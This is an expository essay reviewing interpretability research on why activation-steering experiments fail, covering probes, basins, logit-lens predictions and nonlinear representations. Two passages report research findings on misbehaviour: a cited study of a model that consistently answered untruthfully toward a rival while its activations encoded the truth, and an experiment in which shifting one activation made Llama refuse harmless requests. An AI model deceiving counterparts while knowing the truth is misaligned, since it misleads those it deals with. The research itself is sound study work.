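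The steering results for confidence resemble this case, since the vectors changed how often a model withdrew its answer much more than they changed its accuracy. Unused directions may also be common. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied six model sizes at eight points in training and found that probes could read directions long before those directions had a causal effect. It reports no causal effect at all for most sizes and training points.

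### A decodable variable that did not change decisions

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested a variable unrelated to reasoning quality, which was whether a gain or loss is still open or has been settled. The distinction matters in behavioural economics because of the realization effect, the finding that people take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled, and used 756 pairs to compute a direction from the mean difference in activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. In 91% of 756 other pairs, the prompt with the settled outcome scored higher along this direction.

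They then steered the model on 648 prompts where it had to choose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Pushing towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but pushing the other way also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every steering strength.

Steering shifted the model's answers in the expected direction when it only had to label the outcome. The model chose "realized" for 14.0% of prompts without steering, 19.8% with positive steering and 12.0% with negative steering. This is roughly what the flag would produce, since the description changed but the decision didn't. But the effect is small, and some of the labelling prompts accidentally contained the instructions twice.

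Weak steering could still explain the result for wagers, although Walsh and Barkett argue that it cannot because opposite pushes should at least have had opposite effects. If both pushes were too weak to matter, the changes would be noise, which can easily have the same sign twice. The strongest push was 150. The average gap in readings between settled and open outcomes was 137 in the decision prompts and 417 in the pairs used to build the direction. If these numbers are on the same scale, the strongest push was large enough to cover the gap in the decision prompts but only about a third of the gap in the original pairs.

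Walsh and Barkett limit their conclusion to one model, one layer and one token position. Within those limits, their experiment is a plausible example of a property that a model represents linearly but does not use for a particular decision.

### How much a failed search proves

Premise 2 is a matter of degree. The better the search, the more strongly its failure suggests that no working vector exists. Suppose a search finds a working vector 60% of the time when one exists, and reports a false success 5% of the time when none does. Failure is then 95/40, or about 2.4, times as likely when no working vector exists as when one does. If the search would find an existing vector 95% of the time, with the same false success rate, this ratio rises to 95/5, or 19.

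A search for a steering vector can fail because it uses the best detector as the vector or tests the wrong layer. It can also miss a direction that works by testing it at the wrong strengths. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) suggest why strength matters in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved along an arc from one natural activation to another and measured how much the next few layers stretched each part. The layers stretched the middle of the arc much more than the parts near its ends. Each natural activation therefore seems to lie in a basin, a region where later layers tend to reduce the effect of small disturbances, so a weak steering vector may have little effect even if its direction is right.

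Llama 3 8B Instruct has one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. If other properties work this way, steering along a direction may have almost no effect until it moves the activation across the boundary between basins, and the distance to that boundary may differ between inputs.

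Finlayson and colleagues also chose the steering strength separately for each activation when they steered from English to Chinese. Compared with a fixed strength, this reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19% and increased Chinese tokens by 4%. Their results show that a direction can look weaker than it is when every input is steered with the same strength, though they did not test reasoning quality.

### Continents and odd numbers

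Jayadev Billa proposes a way to predict which concepts a vector can steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa applies a model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens. The score for a concept is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct next token. A second score uses a small trained network to adjust the activation first. Together, the scores define three regimes:

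- If both scores are low, the concept is not yet represented at that layer and no steering method can work.
- If only the score with the trained network is high, the concept is present but nonlinearly encoded, so the mean difference fails.
- If the logit-lens score is high, the mean difference works.

Billa tested this on 24 pairs of words, such as "Europe" and "Asia". In five models, a pair's best logit-lens score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how much steering raised the probability of the target word. Part of this correlation comes from pairs that scored near zero on both measures. Among pairs with a logit-lens score above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but was at least 0.84 in the other three.

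The table shows three of the pairs in Gemma 2 2B. The last column gives the target word's rank among about 256,000 tokens when Billa applied the output step to the steering vector itself.

| | Best logit-lens score | Largest rise in target probability | Rank of target word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe or Asia | 41% | 19.8 points | 3 |
| Solid or liquid | 21% | 14.6 points | 1 |
| Even or odd | 27% | 0.6 points | 15,198 |

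Steering worked for continents and failed for even and odd numbers, although both are concrete. The logit-lens score does not explain the failure, because it is higher for even and odd than for solid and liquid. (Billa's introduction gives 2% for even and odd, which would fit the theory better, but the full results for Gemma give 27%.) The better explanation is that the vector for even and odd numbers did not point towards the target word (last column), so adding it barely made that word more likely.

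The name of the second regime is misleading, because a low logit-lens score means only that the concept is not aligned with the output step, which is one of many possible linear readouts. Billa reports that a trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including layers where steering had no effect. This figure is less informative than it sounds, because always choosing the larger group would have been 88–99% accurate if the probe distinguished the same groups that Billa used to build the steering vectors.

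The first regime also describes a single layer rather than the whole model. At an early layer, a model may not yet have computed which language people speak in Germany. Changing its representation of the country from Germany to Spain could still change the answer, because later layers would use the new country to compute it.

Billa used one-token answers to measure how logit-lens score correlates with steering. The paper also demonstrates steering on longer responses, but only for refusal and for the change from London to Paris. One-token answers suit a question about which continent a country is in, but a vector that made a model check its work might have no effect on the next token and still change the answer 500 tokens later.

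### Whether the right behaviour could have changed

Premise 3 fails if the behaviour had no room to change. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes a test on a model that never answered truthfully when dealing with a rival. A linear probe could read the truth from its activations perfectly, but small pushes along the direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at any strength. This rules out an increase of more than 0.3 percentage points in each condition. The test could not show whether the direction can make the model less truthful, because the rate was already zero.

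Steering can also leave accuracy unchanged because its effects cancel out. A vector that makes a model answer "true" more often will correct some answers and make others wrong. To check for this, the same study ran a version of the experiment that added or subtracted the vector on each question depending on the correct label. A deployed system couldn't do this, because it would need to know the answer already, but the test can reveal an effect that doesn't show up in average accuracy.

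Researchers also need a definition of successful steering. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, defines it as producing the same behavior that a real change in the input would. If steering increases the represented height of a mug, the robot should act as it does when the mug really is higher.

Walsh and Barkett's experiment needs the same comparison. Within their pairs of prompts, differences in readings barely correlated with differences in wagers (r = 0.072). If Gemma's wagers barely depend on whether a loss is settled, even a perfect steering vector should leave them unchanged, so the lack of an effect would not show that steering failed.

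Finally, a model may undo the effect of steering before it finishes its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often. Such recoveries are too rare to explain most null results, but a researcher who checked only the final answer would count them as failed steering.

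### When a failure should count

Failed steering is stronger evidence that a representation is missing if representing something means using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion, under which a system represents something only if it uses information about it in its activations to perform the task in question. By this definition, a direction that researchers can decode but the model doesn't use is not a representation, so causal tests are the right evidence.

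But under Harding's criterion, whether a model represents a property also depends on the task. The flag in the thought experiment would represent correctness for the task of reporting confidence, but not for solving the equation. The 2025 paper objects that this makes claims about representation less general. Even if we accept the criterion, the flag could still be useful for another task when steering it fails to improve the answer to the equation.

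*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* is the best experimental case for the inference. The study used medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least 60% of sampled chains but sometimes got wrong in a long chain. A linear probe distinguished these failures from others only modestly (AUROC 0.67). The paper tested 29 ways of steering the model away from these failures, varying the vector, the layers, the token position and the strength.

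None of the 29 steering configurations reliably raised accuracy. For the main method, the change was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Three checks make this failure informative. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so there was room for improvement. Steering changed 38–56% of answers in the conditions checked, so those vectors were not too weak to have an effect. The same code also steered refusal.

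The paper overstates the combined evidence from its configurations. It puts the probability of so many null results at less than 10⁻¹⁵ if the true effect were at least 2.5 points. That calculation treats the configurations as independent, but they share a model and test questions, and many use similar vectors. A single flaw in how the researchers defined or labelled the failures could have affected every configuration.

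Even this careful null result is poor evidence that the representation is missing. Removing the direction for these failures lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions raised it by an average of 0.3. If the model did not use anything along that direction, removing it should have been as harmless as removing a random one. The paper suggests that the direction overlaps with computation the model needs, or is part of that computation.

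A small nonlinear network trained on the same labels raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104. The gain is modest, and the upper end of the interval for the main fixed-vector method is almost as high, so we cannot be sure that the network was better. The experiment mainly supports the narrower conclusion that fixed vectors built from these examples do not correct these mistakes.

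### Five explanations

A failed attempt to steer has at least five possible explanations. The table lists the results each predicts and an experiment that could help distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Distinguishing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The representation is absent | No probe beats a good baseline that uses only the text, at any layer | Train linear and nonlinear probes on right and wrong answers to the same questions, with several definitions of the property |
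| It is present but nonlinear | A nonlinear probe clearly beats a linear one, and straight steps pass through unnatural states | Steer along a fitted curve and along a straight line between the same two points |
| It is linear but unused | A linear probe works, but changing the direction affects behaviour no more than changing a random one | Swap only the component along the direction between a right and a wrong solution, and measure several behaviours |
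| It is used but different for each input | Vectors for single questions work, but their average does not | Predict each question's vector without its answer, then test it on new questions |
| A better method can steer it | A fixed vector works at another layer or strength, or after different training | Train one vector on the results of complete solutions and compare it with random vectors on new questions |

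The explanations can overlap. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, for example, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a loop through Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the seven days of the week. When they moved an activation from Monday to Thursday along the loop, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

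Both routes end at Thursday, so a nonlinear representation does not always prevent a straight step from working. But no single vector can mean "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Averaging all seven steps makes this obvious:

[(Tue − Mon) + (Wed − Tue) + … + (Mon − Sun)] / 7 = 0

The average difference between each day's activation and the next day's, taken over the whole week, is zero, because each activation is added once and subtracted once. A researcher who steered with this average would therefore add nothing, even though the model represents the days clearly. The representation is nonlinear, and steering it requires a different step for each input.

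In less extreme cases, the differences between paired examples only partly cancel. This may be why Braun found steering less reliable when those differences pointed in different directions. *MetaSteer* (2026) therefore replaces the fixed vector with an intervention that depends on the context.

However, success with a flexible method does not show that the representation is nonlinear. The networks that reduced belief bias in syllogisms could vary both the direction and the size of the change for each argument. A network might succeed only because it learned to vary the size, while the direction stayed the same. Researchers could test this by using one direction for all arguments and letting the network set only the size. If it worked as well as before, one direction would be enough.

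The question-specific directions for reasoning tasks may have worked only because they contained the answers, so the experiment in the table has to predict each vector without the answer.

It is also hard to show that a model doesn't use a direction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating their internal states. Linear probes could read many facts about the puzzles, but removing the probes' directions affected performance about as much as removing random ones. Intervening on the whole state had a much larger effect. The network may not use those facts, or it may keep other copies that survive the removal. In the language experiments, Spanish output often persisted after Srivastav removed one language direction, which suggests that such copies are a real possibility.

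A change in a probe's reading also cannot show whether the representation is missing. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features aligned only with their truth probe, the probe's reading shifted by 24%. Removing the same number of features that also influenced the output shifted the reading by only 5% but flipped about twice as many answers.

The last explanation is the easiest to confirm, since one working vector is enough, and the hardest to rule out, since no finite search can exclude every vector. Learned vectors can give much stronger control than mean differences, but *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that they are more complicated to train and harder to interpret. A learned vector that improves reasoning would refute the claim that no fixed vector can do so. To show that the vector represents correctness, researchers would still have to check that activations along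 it distinguish right from wrong reasoning.
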